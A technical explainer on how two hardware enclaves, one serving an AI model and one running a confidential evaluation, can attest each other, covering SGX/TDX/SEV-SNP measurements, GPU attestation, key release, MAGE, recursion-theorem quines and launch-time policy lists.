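# Mutual attestation and jointly agreed launch policies for two-party enclave workloads

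## What two enclaves must prove to each other before sharing data

Mutual attestation is a procedure by which two programs, each running in hardware-protected memory, check each other's software before they exchange confidential data. It is part of confidential computing, which protects data while a processor is working on it, as well as in storage and in transit. A one-way check is often enough, as when a customer checks a cloud machine before sending it a secret. Two organisations that each have confidential data to protect need checks in both directions, and adding the second check creates a new difficulty.

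An outside evaluator who tests a company's AI model needs to keep the test prompts secret from the company. If the company obtains them, they can end up in the next round of training, by accident or by design, and the scores lose much of their meaning. The company, in turn, needs to protect its model weights, which are expensive to produce, and its serving code, which it treats as a trade secret. As Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) explain in *Double Blind Evals*, an evaluator who tests through the company's ordinary interface gives it the prompts in plain text. The evaluator could ask for the weights instead, but Trask, Messing and colleagues know of no outside evaluator who has received a frontier model's weights in the clear in order to protect a benchmark.

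Suppose instead that the company puts its model in one protected compartment, the serving compartment, and the evaluator puts its prompts and scoring code in another, the testing compartment. The testing compartment sends prompts and receives answers, along with token probabilities or internal activations if the test requires them. Only the agreed scores leave the two compartments. Before the first prompt goes out, the evaluator needs to know that the software in the serving compartment will not pass it on to the company. Before the first answer goes back, the company needs to know that the software in the testing compartment will run the agreed test and will not keep model outputs for someone to study later.

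### Enclaves and measurements

An enclave, or trusted execution environment, is a program or virtual machine whose memory the processor encrypts and isolates from whoever operates the machine. Intel's older SGX protects a single program, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine. The chip creates a new memory key when the enclave starts and destroys it when the enclave stops. The operator can still shut the enclave down but cannot read its memory.

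Encryption alone would not help the evaluator much, because the operator chooses which software to load, and an enclave hides a program that steals prompts just as well as one that doesn't. So the hardware, or the software that launches the enclave, also takes a measurement, which is a cryptographic hash of what it loaded. A hash is a short, fixed-length fingerprint of data. Changing one bit of the data changes the hash completely, and for the hash functions in use, nobody knows how to construct two inputs with the same hash.

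*MAGE* (Chen and Zhang, 2020) describes the instructions SGX uses to measure an enclave. The processor starts a running SHA-256 hash when it creates the enclave. For every 4,096-byte page of memory, it adds the page's position and access permissions to the hash, then the contents, 256 bytes at a time. A last instruction adds the total length and fixes the 256-bit result, which is the enclave's measurement. Loading the same pages in a different order gives a different measurement.

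A virtual machine is measured in stages as it boots. *RFC 9334* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023), the remote attestation architecture published by the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), gives the example of a device with start-up code in read-only memory, a bootloader and an operating system kernel. The read-only code hashes the bootloader before starting it, the bootloader does the same for the kernel, and the kernel could then hash an application. Each layer records the next layer's hash where that next layer cannot alter it. Nothing measures the bottom layer, so confidence in it must come from the manufacturer. The trusted computing base is everything that must behave correctly for the protection to hold, from that bottom layer up to the application.

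### What the signed evidence contains

A remote party can rely on a measurement only if the machine's operator could not have forged it. The measurement therefore arrives in a report, called evidence, signed with a key that chains back to the hardware or platform maker. The maker burns secrets into each chip at the factory, the chip derives its signing key from them, and the maker publishes certificates for the matching public keys.

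*EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* (Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard by engineers at Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA, lists the fields for TDX. The MRTD register holds the hash of the virtual machine's initial contents, and four more registers, RTMR0 to RTMR3, hold further measurements taken as it runs. Other fields hold version numbers for Intel's firmware and a 48-byte configuration value, MRCONFIGID. The software inside the virtual machine can fill a further 64 bytes, for instance with a random number from the verifier or with a public key, to tie the report to a particular connection.

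The evaluator must also check the debug flag, which is easy to overlook. In debug mode, the host can read the virtual machine's private memory. An evaluator who compared MRTD with the expected value but ignored the flag could send the prompts to the right software and still expose them to the host. The launch policy, which states what must be present before data moves, therefore has to cover settings and versions as well as hashes.

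Chen and Zhang split the whole exercise into three questions: whether the thing at the other end is an enclave, what its identity is, and whether that identity deserves trust. The hardware settles the first two. The third is up to the party doing the checking, who needs a reference value, the measurement it expects to see. SGX also offers a looser kind of identity, the hash of the developer's signing key, and a verifier can choose to accept anything that developer has signed. That works inside one company. Here it would let the model owner sign a serving program that copies out prompts, and the check would still pass, so the exact measurement has to carry the weight. (How anyone gets from a bare hash to knowledge of what the code does is a separate matter, which depends on reproducible builds and on who may read the source.)

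### Why the GPU needs its own check

Large models run on graphics processors (GPUs), which are separate devices with their own memory and firmware. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) explain in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* why the CPU's protection does not extend to the GPU. The GPU has to hold weights and prompts unencrypted to compute on them, and anyone who controls the host can access the PCIe link between the two chips. A CPU attestation report can pass every check even if the GPU is running in its ordinary unprotected mode.

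NVIDIA's confidential-computing GPUs, starting with the Hopper generation, therefore produce their own evidence. NVIDIA documents the process only in part, and Gu and colleagues worked it out on an H100 by instrumenting the driver and intercepting calls. Each GPU has a unique identity key, fused in at manufacture. At start-up, it derives an attestation key from a fused secret and measurements of its firmware. It uses the attestation key to sign a report of 64 records, each containing the hash of a component or setting. A verifier inside the CPU's virtual machine follows a chain of five certificates up to NVIDIA's root and checks with NVIDIA whether it has revoked any of them. The verifier then downloads NVIDIA's signed reference values for that driver and firmware version and compares them with the report.

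After a GPU passes attestation, the user or the control software must still explicitly set it to a ready state before it can take work, according to NVIDIA's documentation. In the arrangement Gu and colleagues describe, the software that checks and configures the GPU runs in the CPU enclave, so the CPU's measurement needs to cover that software, and a compromise of the enclave also undoes the GPU's protection. Intel (2026) therefore says GPU-only attestation is incomplete and recommends a composite check, in which Intel's service verifies the CPU evidence, passes the GPU evidence to NVIDIA's service, and returns both results in one token. Kostal and colleagues say secrets should be released only once the verifier has established that the CPU, the virtual machine and every attached GPU are bound together and trusted.

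When a model is too big for one GPU, the connections between GPUs also need protection. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that H100s leave both their own memory and the NVLink connections between GPUs unencrypted, and that the next generation, Blackwell, encrypts both. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran the same inference workloads with protection on and off on a machine with eight B200 GPUs. Protection reduced throughput by about 1 to 3% with a well-configured stack and 30 to 40% with a badly configured one. They did not time attestation or start-up. The draft by Kostal and colleagues assumes that GPUs do not share confidential data over NVLink, so it does not currently cover a serving compartment that uses NVLink to spread one model across several GPUs.

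### Who plays which part

RFC 9334 names the roles in remote attestation, which is useful because one organisation often plays several. The table lists the roles for one direction, in which the evaluator's side checks the serving compartment.

| Role | What it does | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces evidence about itself | The serving compartment |
| Endorser | Vouches that the attester's hardware measures and signs correctly | Intel or AMD for the CPU, NVIDIA for the GPU |
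| Reference value provider | Supplies the measurements to expect | NVIDIA for GPU firmware; for the serving software, a matter for negotiation |
| Verifier | Compares evidence with reference values under a stated policy | The testing compartment, or a service the evaluator trusts |
| Relying party | Acts on the verifier's result | The testing compartment, which sends the prompts or withholds them |

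Attestation in the other direction works the same way, with the compartments swapped. Each compartment then acts as attester, verifier and relying party at once, which Birkholz and colleagues expressly allow. They also allow comparisons other than strict equality, so a policy may accept any value in a set or range.

Evidence reveals which firmware and software versions a machine runs, which is useful to an attacker, so an attester may reasonably want to check the verifier before showing it anything. When attestation runs both ways, the exchange never begins if both sides insist on this. Birkholz and colleagues note that one side's evidence must therefore typically be safe to show to a party that nobody has checked yet.

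### From a passed check to a decrypted model

A verifier's approval protects nothing unless the data stays locked until the approval comes. The usual lock is key release: handing over a decryption key only to an enclave whose evidence satisfies the policy. RFC 9334 already lists the case of a manufacturer that releases a machine-learning model, or the key to one, after a device passes attestation. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) gives a reference design for model weights, which goes roughly as follows:

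1. The model owner encrypts the weights and leaves them in ordinary storage. A key management service keeps the key.
2. The enclave starts, opens a secure channel to the service, and sends its evidence, which includes a temporary public key.
3. The service checks the evidence against its policy. If it passes, the service encrypts the weight key with the temporary public key and sends it back.
4. The enclave, which alone has the matching private key, recovers the weight key and decrypts the weights in protected memory.

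The encrypted weights can then be stored almost anywhere, because reading them requires satisfying a policy rather than knowing a key. But anyone who can edit the policy can read the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe an attacker who takes over the model owner's administrator account at a cloud provider, finds the encrypted weights, and changes one line of the key service's policy to gain access. Running the service on the model owner's own machine removes that risk, but the owner must then build the service and validate evidence correctly. Running it inside the enclave also avoids the outside connection, but is even harder to build.

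In the running example, the evaluator does the same with its prompts. Each release depends on a one-way check. The company's key service checks the serving compartment, and the evaluator's key service checks the testing compartment. Each compartment then holds its own side's secrets, but the two compartments have not yet checked each other.

### One shared enclave or two compartments

Putting everything in one enclave avoids that last step. Trask and colleagues did this when they tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on unpublished prompts from the AILuminate safety benchmark, with the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) as evaluator. Their enclave was a TDX virtual machine with one H100. One party launches the enclave, both request a signed hash of its software, both upload their material, and the code runs only after both approve it. The two verifiers are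 people with laptops outside the enclave, who each perform ordinary one-way attestation by comparing the same measurement with the same expected value.

Approval is difficult because each side has to satisfy itself about code that the other would rather not show, and all of it runs within one protected boundary. Trask and colleagues propose letting each party black out parts of its code while the enclave checks that the hidden parts call only functions on an approved list. This proved too large an engineering job for Gemini because the serving software relied on proprietary components, so nobody could inspect or list all of it. The team told AVERI about this limitation, and AVERI accepted the set-up anyway.

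Separate compartments keep the scoring code and answer key out of the model owner's enclave, and the weights out of the evaluator's. Each side then has to examine only the software that will touch its data. Hidden code is still a problem, because the prompts have to enter the serving compartment. There are also now two measurements, and each compartment must know the other's.

The two owners could also run these checks from outside the enclaves. Chen and Zhang note that a trusted user or third party can attest each enclave in turn and introduce them to each other. But security then also depends on that outsider's machine and everything installed on it, not just on the enclaves and the processor. If the enclaves are to do the checking themselves, each needs its peer's reference value stored where the machine's operator cannot tamper with it. If the value were in an ordinary file, the operator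 could replace the measurement of the agreed serving program with that of a leaky one. Every check would still pass, and the testing enclave would send the prompts to the leaky program.

### Why each side cannot simply contain the other's measurement

When only one enclave checks the other, developers store the expected measurement in the checking enclave's program. That program's own measurement covers everything in it, so tampering would show. This approach fails when each enclave must check the other, as a toy hash can illustrate.

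Let each compartment consist of a code number and a two-digit slot for its peer's measurement. The serving code is 17 and the testing code is 42. To measure a compartment, add three times the slot to the code number and keep the last two digits. Start with the serving compartment's slot at 00 and fill in each slot as the values become available:

| Build | Peer's measurement in the slot | Calculation | Resulting measurement |
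|---|---|---|---|
| Serving, first | 00 | 17 + 0 = 17 | 17 |
| Testing, first | 17 | 42 + 51 = 93 | 93 |
| Serving, second | 93 | 17 + 279 = 296 | 96 |
| Testing, second | 96 | 42 + 288 = 330 | 30 |
| Serving, third | 30 | 17 + 90 = 107 | 07 |
| Testing, third | 07 | 42 + 21 = 63 | 63 |

After the second row, the testing compartment can correctly recognise the serving compartment, which would be enough if the check only had to run in that direction. In the third row, writing 93 into the serving compartment changes its measurement from 17 to 96, so the 17 stored in the testing compartment is out of date. Correcting it changes the testing compartment's measurement from 93 to 30, which makes the 93 stored in the serving compartment out of date, and so on.

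Trying for longer would not help, because no pair of measurements satisfies both compartments' rules. The serving compartment's rule (an odd number plus three times the other measurement) requires one measurement to be odd and the other even, while the testing compartment's rule requires both to be odd or both to be even. With a real 256-bit hash, a matching pair might exist, but the only known way to find it is to try something like 2<sup>256</sup> values.

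Chen and Zhang compare the situation to a deadlock, in which each developer waits for the other to finish first. Imamura (2026), in *Bootstrapping Mutual Attestation with Kleene's Second Recursion Theorem*, calls it the reference-value bootstrapping problem. Imamura states that hard-coding works as long as the references between programs never form a loop, and that two programs that check each other form the smallest such loop. Leaving the slot for the reference value out of the measurement would break the loop, but the operator could then write anything there undetected, unless the evidence reported the slot's contents separately.

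Engineers have found several solutions. For two parties who distrust each other, these reduce to three options for where to keep the reference values.

One approach is to keep the measurements in the code indirectly. Each enclave carries enough information about its peer to compute the peer's measurement at run time, without outside input or a third party. Chen and Zhang do this, as does Imamura with a different construction.

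Another option is to leave the code unchanged and give each enclave an agreed list when it starts. The list, or a hash of it, goes into a configuration field that the hardware fixes at launch and reports in the evidence but does not include in the code measurement. The same program can then run under different agreements, as long as each side checks which list the other received.

The remaining option is to use a neutral component, a third enclave or service that neither party controls alone. It holds the policy or checks both enclaves itself, and each enclave needs to recognise only that component. The parties must then agree on who builds it, who may change its list, and why either of them should trust it.

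## The case for building each side's measurement into the other's code

If each compartment can compute the other's measurement from its own contents, nobody has to supply that measurement at launch and no outsider has to vouch for it. The model owner and the evaluator then depend only on the two programs they have agreed on and on the chip makers, who certify the hardware under every arrangement.

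With this design, one measurement also covers the whole agreement. The evaluator's key service releases the prompts only to a testing compartment with a particular measurement. If that compartment's contents also determine which serving program it will accept, the operator has no separate list to tamper with. Changing the compartment to accept a different program changes its measurement, so the key service withholds the prompts.

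Arrangements that bring in a third party give this up. Apache Teaclave's *Mutual Attestation* describes how one open-source platform for SGX services avoids the circular reference. Auditors whom every participant trusts inspect each service, and each service contains the auditors' public keys instead of its peers' measurements. As Imamura points out, the auditors then decide which programs are acceptable, so every participant must keep trusting them.

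Chen and Zhang use OPERA to illustrate the problem with checking in only one direction. In this attestation service, a server enclave checks each client enclave before giving it a signing key, but the client enclave cannot check the server. Code on the user's side has to do that instead, so it becomes part of the trusted computing base. An attacker could also give the client enclave the attacker's own key and exploit the resulting error messages against the user.

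### Finishing a hash that someone else started

MAGE, Chen and Zhang's method, breaks the loop by having each enclave store an unfinished version of the other's hash, which depends only on what the other side has already fixed.

SHA-256 works through its input in 64-byte blocks. Between blocks it keeps a state of eight 32-bit numbers, and the next state depends only on the current state and the next block. Anyone who has the state at some point, the number of bytes hashed so far and the remaining data can therefore finish the hash without seeing anything that came before. (Cryptographers usually regard this as a nuisance, because it lets an attacker who knows only a message's hash and length compute the hash of a longer message.)

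In the running example, MAGE works as follows:

1. Each organisation reserves an empty section in its compartment, starting at a page boundary, and arranges for the processor to load that section last.
2. Each runs the hash over everything before the section and stops. It records the state, the number of bytes hashed, and the section's position and access permissions.
3. The organisations exchange these records, put both into one list in an agreed order, and write the same list into both reserved sections. Each compartment now has its final contents and so its final measurement.
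4. When the testing compartment needs the serving compartment's measurement, it looks up the serving compartment's record in its own section. It restarts the hash from the recorded state, feeds in the list, and finishes the calculation.
5. It compares the result with the measurement in the serving compartment's evidence. The serving compartment does the same in the other direction.

The fourth step works because the list is the only part of the serving compartment not yet hashed, and the testing compartment has an identical copy.

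In symbols, let C<sub>S</sub> and C<sub>T</sub> be the contents of the serving and testing compartments before the reserved section, and let s(C) be the hash state after C. Leaving out the byte counts and positions, the shared list A and the two measurements are:

A = s(C<sub>S</sub>) ‖ s(C<sub>T</sub>)

M<sub>S</sub> = finish(s(C<sub>S</sub>), A)

M<sub>T</sub> = finish(s(C<sub>T</sub>), A)

Here ‖ joins two pieces of data, and finish(s, A) continues the hash from state s through A to the end. Neither measurement appears on the right-hand side of any line, so the definitions are not circular.

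The toy hash that failed earlier, which added three times the number in a slot to the compartment's code number and kept the last two digits, can illustrate this with numbers. Each compartment now has two slots, filled with the two code numbers, 17 for serving and 42 for testing, which stand in for the unfinished hashes.

| Step | Serving compartment | Testing compartment |
|---|---|---|
| State after its own code | 17 | 42 |
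| Add 3 × 17 for the first slot | 68 | 93 |
| Add 3 × 42 for the second slot | 194 | 219 |
| Keep the last two digits | **94** | **19** |

The testing compartment can compute the serving compartment's expected measurement without the serving code: it reads 17 from its own first slot, adds 51 and 126, and gets 94.

Suppose the operator swaps in a leaky serving program whose code number is 18. Its measurement is 95, or 98 if the operator also writes 18 into its first slot, and the testing compartment rejects both. The operator could instead write 18 into the testing compartment's first slot, but that changes the testing compartment's measurement from 19 to 22, so the evaluator's key service never releases the prompts.

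### What MAGE costs to run

Each record in the list takes 48 bytes, of which 32 hold the hash state. A 4,096-byte page, after 8 bytes for a counter, has room for 85 records, and two organisations need only two. Chen and Zhang derived one measurement in an average of 21.7 microseconds over 10,000 runs on a laptop with an Intel Core i5 processor. The size of the peer does not affect this time, because the calculation starts from the stored state and hashes only the last page.

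Each enclave needed 62 KB of extra memory, mostly for the added code. Larger groups need a longer list, and the time grows with its length, but a list of 10,000 enclaves takes up only 472 KB.

The engineering is a bigger burden than the computation. Chen and Zhang had to extend Intel's SGX development kit with a library that reserves the section, a signing tool that extracts and inserts the records, and a loader that puts the section last. Only developers use the first two, but every machine that hosts such an enclave needs the modified loader.

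They also sketch a version that keeps Intel's loader. The list then sits in the middle of the enclave, and each record gains a hash of everything after the list. At run time, the host supplies the later part from ordinary storage, and the checking enclave compares it with the stored hash before finishing the calculation. This takes longer when a lot of material follows the list. Their open-source prototype, *linux sgx mage*, uses the modified loader and includes a sample in which three enclaves derive one another's measurements.

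### What the security proofs cover

Two groups have since proved security results about MAGE, using different models. In *πRA*, Lanckriet, Busi and Devriese (2023) compared an ideal world with a more realistic one. In the ideal world, programs have names, and a message sent to a name always reaches the right program. In the realistic world, programs have only attestation and must use MAGE to recognise each other. They proved that anything an attacker can achieve in the realistic world, an attacker can also achieve in the ideal one, so if a program protects a secret in the ideal world, its translation into the realistic world protects it too.

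The proof holds only if the ideal attacker may start extra copies of the genuine programs, a condition that Chen and Zhang had not mentioned. Lanckriet and colleagues illustrate it with an enclave that answers 5 to the first request and 6 to every later one. A client that asks twice should never receive 5 twice, but an attacker can make this happen by sending the second request to a new copy, which also has the correct measurement. The same attack would bypass a limit on the number of prompts if the serving compartment kept the count only in memory, since a new copy starts from zero.

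When a client talks to only one enclave, the two can prevent this by agreeing on a session key first and using it for the whole conversation. With more participants, this is harder because they all have to establish that they are dealing with the same copy. MAGE shares this weakness with every check that identifies a program only by its measurement, since such a check accepts any copy of the program.

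The second proof works at the level of individual machine instructions. *Cerisier* (Rousseau, Carnier and colleagues, 2026) presents a program logic, a set of rules for proving what programs do. The logic applies to a model of a capability machine, a processor on which each pointer carries permissions that software cannot forge. One case study is a MAGE-style exchange between two enclaves, A and B.

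In an exchange studied by Rousseau and colleagues, enclave A signs the number 42 and enclave B signs 43. An adversary starts both enclaves, carries all the messages between them, and can run any code. Each enclave holds a table of partial identities, which it uses to reconstruct the other's full identity before accepting the signed number. Rousseau and colleagues prove that if the exchange reaches the final check, that check succeeds, whatever the adversary does. They checked the proof with Rocq, a proof assistant. The adversary can still stop the exchange by withholding messages.

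The circularity arises again in the proof, because A and B are each safe to rely on only if the other is. Rousseau and colleagues resolve it with Löb induction, a rule that lets them assume the claim for later steps of execution while proving it for the current one.

The proof also needs two assumptions about hashes. The first is that different inputs never have the same hash. No hash of fixed length can guarantee this, so the model allows hashes to be integers of any size. The second is that the hash of two pieces of memory placed end to end equals a combination of their separate hashes:

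hash(code ‖ table) = hash(code) combined with hash(table)

SHA-256 doesn't work this way. An enclave using the real MAGE must continue the hash from the stored state through the table, which it can do because it has the table. The assumption simplifies the arithmetic but keeps the logic of the scheme.

The Cerisier result covers only local attestation, in which both enclaves run on the same machine. Rousseau and colleagues say that attestation between machines would require a model of cryptography, and leave proofs of confidentiality for future work. An evaluator mainly wants to know that the prompts stay secret from a company whose model may run in another data centre. The result by Lanckriet and colleagues is closer to that need, and it treats attestation and communication as ideal operations. Neither proof covers Intel's actual hardware or the prototype's code.

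### Two programs that can write out each other's source

Imamura removes the loop by having each program reproduce the other's complete source code, then build and measure it as the platform would. The method treats the hash function as a black box.

This need not repeat the original problem, in which each program contains the other's source and so never ends, because a program can write out a text without containing a full copy of it. An English example is the instruction: *Write the next phrase twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the next phrase twice, the second time in quotation marks:"* Anyone who follows it writes out the whole instruction. The quoted phrase is data that the reader uses twice, first without quotation marks and then with them. Programmers call a program that prints its own source in this way a quine.

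Imamura states the two-program version as a pair of equations. Let e<sub>S</sub> and e<sub>T</sub> be the unknown source texts of the serving and testing programs:

behaviour of e<sub>S</sub> = f<sub>S</sub>(e<sub>S</sub>, e<sub>T</sub>)

behaviour of e<sub>T</sub> = f<sub>T</sub>(e<sub>S</sub>, e<sub>T</sub>)

The functions on the right describe what each program should do, and they can use both source texts. For instance, f<sub>T</sub> might be "compute the measurement of e<sub>S</sub>, compare it with the evidence, and send the prompts if they match". The unknowns appear on both sides, so a solution is a fixed point, meaning a pair of texts that behave as required when the requirements refer to those same texts.

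Stephen Kleene proved in 1938 that a single equation of this kind always has a solution, a result known as his second recursion theorem. A later form of the theorem extends this to any finite number of programs. The proof also shows how to construct them. The earlier toy example had no solution because each compartment literally had to contain the other's measurement. Kleene's theorem only requires each program to behave as though it had been given the other's text.

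Imamura's tool PyReflect follows the recipe for programs written in Python. Each file it produces has five parts:

- a fixed header;
- a line stating which program this is;
- a block of data;
- a routine for reassembling files;
- the program's own instructions.

The data block contains the header, the routine and the instructions of both programs, but not itself. To write out its peer's file, a program prints the header, the peer's name, the data block unchanged, the routine, and the peer's instructions. The result matches the real file byte for byte. A second tool, NixReflect, does the same for Nix, a language for describing software builds.

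### The two prototypes

In the first prototype, two Python scripts attest each other using a TPM, a security component that signs measurements of a computer's software. Some systems measure a script's source file directly, so each script only has to reassemble its peer's source and hash it. The scripts agree on a key, exchange signed reports tied to that key, and compare the reported measurements with the ones they computed. They exchange encrypted messages only after both checks pass.

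This prototype shows that the derivation works but gives no real protection. Imamura used software emulators in place of physical TPMs, so the signatures are not hardware-backed. Each script also measures itself, so a valid report does not prove which script is running. In a production system, a trusted part of the operating system would measure the scripts.

The second prototype uses Nitro Enclaves, which are isolated virtual machines in Amazon's cloud. Amazon's platform measures the finished enclave image, so an enclave that has reassembled its peer's source must also build a byte-for-byte identical image from it. Amazon's standard build tool does not generally produce identical images from identical source. Imamura used Nix and another image builder instead, and each enclave then computed the same measurements that the tools had recorded when building its peer. The enclaves do not exchange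 evidence, so the prototype covers deriving reference values but not a complete mutual attestation.

Rebuilding the peer's image and deriving its measurements took about 6.8 seconds, averaged over ten runs on each enclave. A second version, which only hashed the reassembled source, took less than 0.1 seconds. The comparison isolates the build time. The faster version could not replace the slower one on Nitro, because the platform does not report a hash of the source. From launch to result, the rebuilding version took about 8.5 seconds and the hashing version about 1.5.

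A seven-second delay at the start matters little to an evaluation that runs for hours. But the enclaves in this test only rebuilt each other, and each had 2 GB of memory and an image of about 50 MB. Imamura expects larger programs to take longer and need more memory, because each enclave must contain the build tools and everything that goes into its peer. A serving program for a large model depends on far more software than the test enclaves did, and Imamura has no timings at that scale. Imamura also suggests doing the build in advance inside another enclave that certifies the result, which would remove the delay and the need to include build tools in each enclave.

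### Guarantees in the code and guarantees from outside

Imamura uses these constructions to distinguish two kinds of guarantee. A guarantee is intrinsic if everything an enclave uses to derive its peer's reference value is part of its own measured code. It is external if the value arrives from elsewhere after the hardware has measured that code. An external value may come from a trusted service, or from an untrusted host, in which case the enclaves only compare the values with each other. In both cases, the enclave cannot tell which program the value stands for.

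Imamura's construction lets an enclave rebuild itself and compare the result with its own evidence, which catches unreliable builds and deployment mistakes. The enclave can also inspect its peer's source and confirm that the peer will check it in return. An auditor who has either program's source can reconstruct both programs and see exactly what each will accept.

The benefit to the auditor seems more important than the benefit to the running compartment. An enclave can confirm that its peer runs particular code, but people have to decide before the build whether that code would leak prompts. For a running compartment, the practical benefit is that nobody can give it the wrong reference value at launch. If the reference value comes from outside the code, its hash can still appear in the evidence, but someone has to remember to check it.

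MAGE provides only part of this. The peer's measurement comes from the enclave's own contents, so the host cannot replace it unnoticed. But the shared list contains hash states, which don't reveal a program's behaviour, so an auditor of a MAGE enclave has to obtain the peer's code separately.

### What the methods demand of the two parties

Both methods fix the membership when the organisations build their programs. Neither side can add a third compartment or change its own program without rebuilding the other's. Chen and Zhang say this is intentional because a changed program may behave differently, so the other party should inspect it again before trusting it. This suits a model owner and an evaluator who have agreed on one test, but it works much less well for a company with many evaluators, because each new testing program would require rebuilding the serving compartment and every testing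 compartment already in the group. An urgent security patch to either program would also force both sides to rebuild.

MAGE also depends on how the platform measures code. The platform must hash the contents in a known order, and developers must be able to resume the hash from an intermediate state and control where the shared list falls in that order. Chen and Zhang argue that other platforms with hash-based measurements, including AMD's encrypted virtual machines, can meet these conditions, and that enclaves of different types could check each other. Imamura replies that they give no detailed procedure for AMD's machines, and that each platform would need its own changes to build tools and loaders. If the two compartments ran on different platforms, each would also have to complete the other platform's calculation.

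This matters for the running example because the prototype is for SGX, whereas a large model with a GPU needs a virtual machine. TDX spreads a virtual machine's measurements over several registers. Imamura's method avoids this difficulty by using each platform's ordinary build and measurement tools, provided the build is reproducible.

The GPU does not add another loop. Its firmware does not refer to either compartment's measurement, so a compartment can hold the expected firmware values or obtain signed values from NVIDIA. In the second case, an outsider again supplies reference values, but both parties already trust NVIDIA for the hardware.

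The most serious objection to the recursion method is that each program must contain the source code of both. The weights and prompts stay out, because the key services release them only after launch. But the company would have to share its serving code and the evaluator its scoring code, which they may want to keep private. Enclave memory would not hide the code, because someone has to combine the two sources before either program's enclave exists. The parties could do that inside a third enclave, but they would then have to agree on its software, and the reason for choosing this method was to avoid a third component.

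Running the same program in both compartments has the same drawback. The program would contain both the serving code and the testing code, and a launch setting would select one. Since both compartments should then have the same measurement, each can read the value it expects of its peer from its own evidence, without MAGE or a quine. The evidence must also show which role each compartment has taken. Imamura notes that a party can rely on this only if it knows from the code that the role cannot change after launch.

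MAGE lets the company keep its source private, because a member can join the group by contributing its unfinished hash and the size and position information needed to complete it. In Chen and Zhang's workflow, the developers first share their enclaves so that each can inspect the other's. Chen and Zhang treat private code as an extension of this workflow. An evaluator who accepts the extension can be sure that the serving compartment runs the program that matches the hash, but hasn't seen what that program does.

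## The case for an agreed list supplied at launch

If the model owner and the evaluator keep each other's measurements out of their programs, each program has one fixed measurement that doesn't depend on the other's. The operator of each machine instead gives the compartment those measurements in a separate list at start-up, and the evidence shows which list the compartment received.

An agreed list supplied at launch suits a company with many evaluators better than MAGE or the recursion-theorem construction does. The serving program keeps the measurement that earlier evaluators examined, and only the list differs between agreements. Neither side needs the other's source code or build tools for the check. The two compartments can also run on different hardware, because a list can hold measurements from any platform and nobody has to recompute them.

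The operator supplies the list, but enclaves are meant to protect data from the operator. The design therefore has to make any substitution of the list visible to someone who can act on it.

### Decent's authorisation list

*Secure Distributed Applications the DECENT Way* (Zheng and Arden, 2020) describes Decent, an SGX platform for applications whose parts run on machines owned by people who do not trust each other. The paper's main example is a ride-sharing service with no central company, in which strangers host the programs that match riders to drivers and calculate prices.

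Each program loads an authorisation list when it starts. Each entry pairs a code measurement with the name of a job, such as matching trips or taking payments. Several measurements can share a job, so builds for different platforms can work side by side. The program loads the list as data after the processor has measured the code, so the list does not affect the measurement. The list then cannot change unless the host launches a new instance.

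Decent runs a small helper enclave on each machine to include the list in the evidence. The helper creates a key pair and obtains a report, signed by Intel, that ties the public key to the helper's code. Each program on that machine then proves its measurement to the helper and sends it the list. The helper issues a certificate containing the program's public key, measurement and list.

When two programs connect, they exchange certificates. Each program checks Intel's signature, confirms that the other's helper is on its own list, and looks up the other program's measurement under the expected job. Each program also requires the two lists to be identical.

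Zheng and Arden use three programs to explain why the lists must match. Program A checks B's code and finds it genuine. But B gets the measurement of the program it should accept as C from its host, and the host supplies the measurement of a malicious program. B then passes A's messages to that program, and A cannot detect this by checking B's code. If A also compares its list with B's, it finds a program on B's list that is not on its own and refuses to connect.

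The protocol was tested with ProVerif, a tool that searches automatically for attacks on cryptographic protocols. In the model, one honest program holds the secret, and the attacker chooses the list for every other program and can run malicious programs in genuine enclaves. ProVerif took two minutes to confirm that the secret stays secret and four hours to confirm that nobody can forge the data. The model assumes that the program with the secret has the right list.

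Programs can reuse their certificates, so new connections take little work. In a test with six storage nodes, Decent handled up to 7.5 times as many requests as a version that repeated remote attestation for every session. The advantage disappeared at about 800 requests per session, so an evaluation that keeps one connection open would gain little speed.

### Fields that the host sets once

Hardware can now do part of the helper's work using the launch-time configuration field, which the host fills in once and which the signed evidence includes. Zheng and Arden noted that SGX's version of this field, part of a feature called Key Separation and Sharing, could hold a Decent list, although the programs would still have to make the same comparisons.

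Edgeless Systems' *AMD SEV-SNP attestation* describes the launch sequence on AMD's machines. The host gives the virtual machine its memory one page at a time, and AMD's secure processor adds each page to the measurement. The host supplies the HOST_DATA value when it ends the launch. The secure processor copies this value into later reports without interpreting it.

The fields differ in size, according to the *Initdata Specification* of Confidential Containers, an open-source project for running containers (packaged applications) in enclaves:

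| Platform | Field | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Intel SGX | CONFIG_ID | 64 bytes |
| Intel TDX | MRCONFIGID | 48 bytes |
| AMD SEV-SNP | HOST_DATA | 32 bytes |

In *SRAS* (2024), a scheme for several parties working together, each party's enclave instead hashes its public signing key and the negotiated policy into the part of its report that enclave software fills in after launch. This works on hardware with no launch field, but the verifier must trust the enclave's code to report the policy correctly.

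Microsoft uses the launch field in a commercial service, Confidential Containers on Azure Container Instances. *Parma* (Johnson, Volos and colleagues, 2023) describes the design. The customer writes a policy listing the container images and commands that a virtual machine may run, and the policy's hash goes into HOST_DATA. Software inside the virtual machine refuses everything else. The customer can then release keys only to a virtual machine with the expected measurement and policy. In the paper's tests, enforcing the policies added less than 1% to the performance overhead. These policies control what runs inside a virtual machine, not which peers it may talk to, but a list of peers can use the same field. Red Hat (2026) offers measured start-up data of this kind in its OpenShift platform.

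### Fitting a long list into a short field

A list for two virtual machines does not fit into these fields. On SEV-SNP, the measurement is a SHA-384 hash (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, *AMD SEV-SNP*, 2026). This hash is 48 bytes long, which is too long for HOST_DATA. The host therefore puts a shorter hash of the list in HOST_DATA and delivers the list separately.

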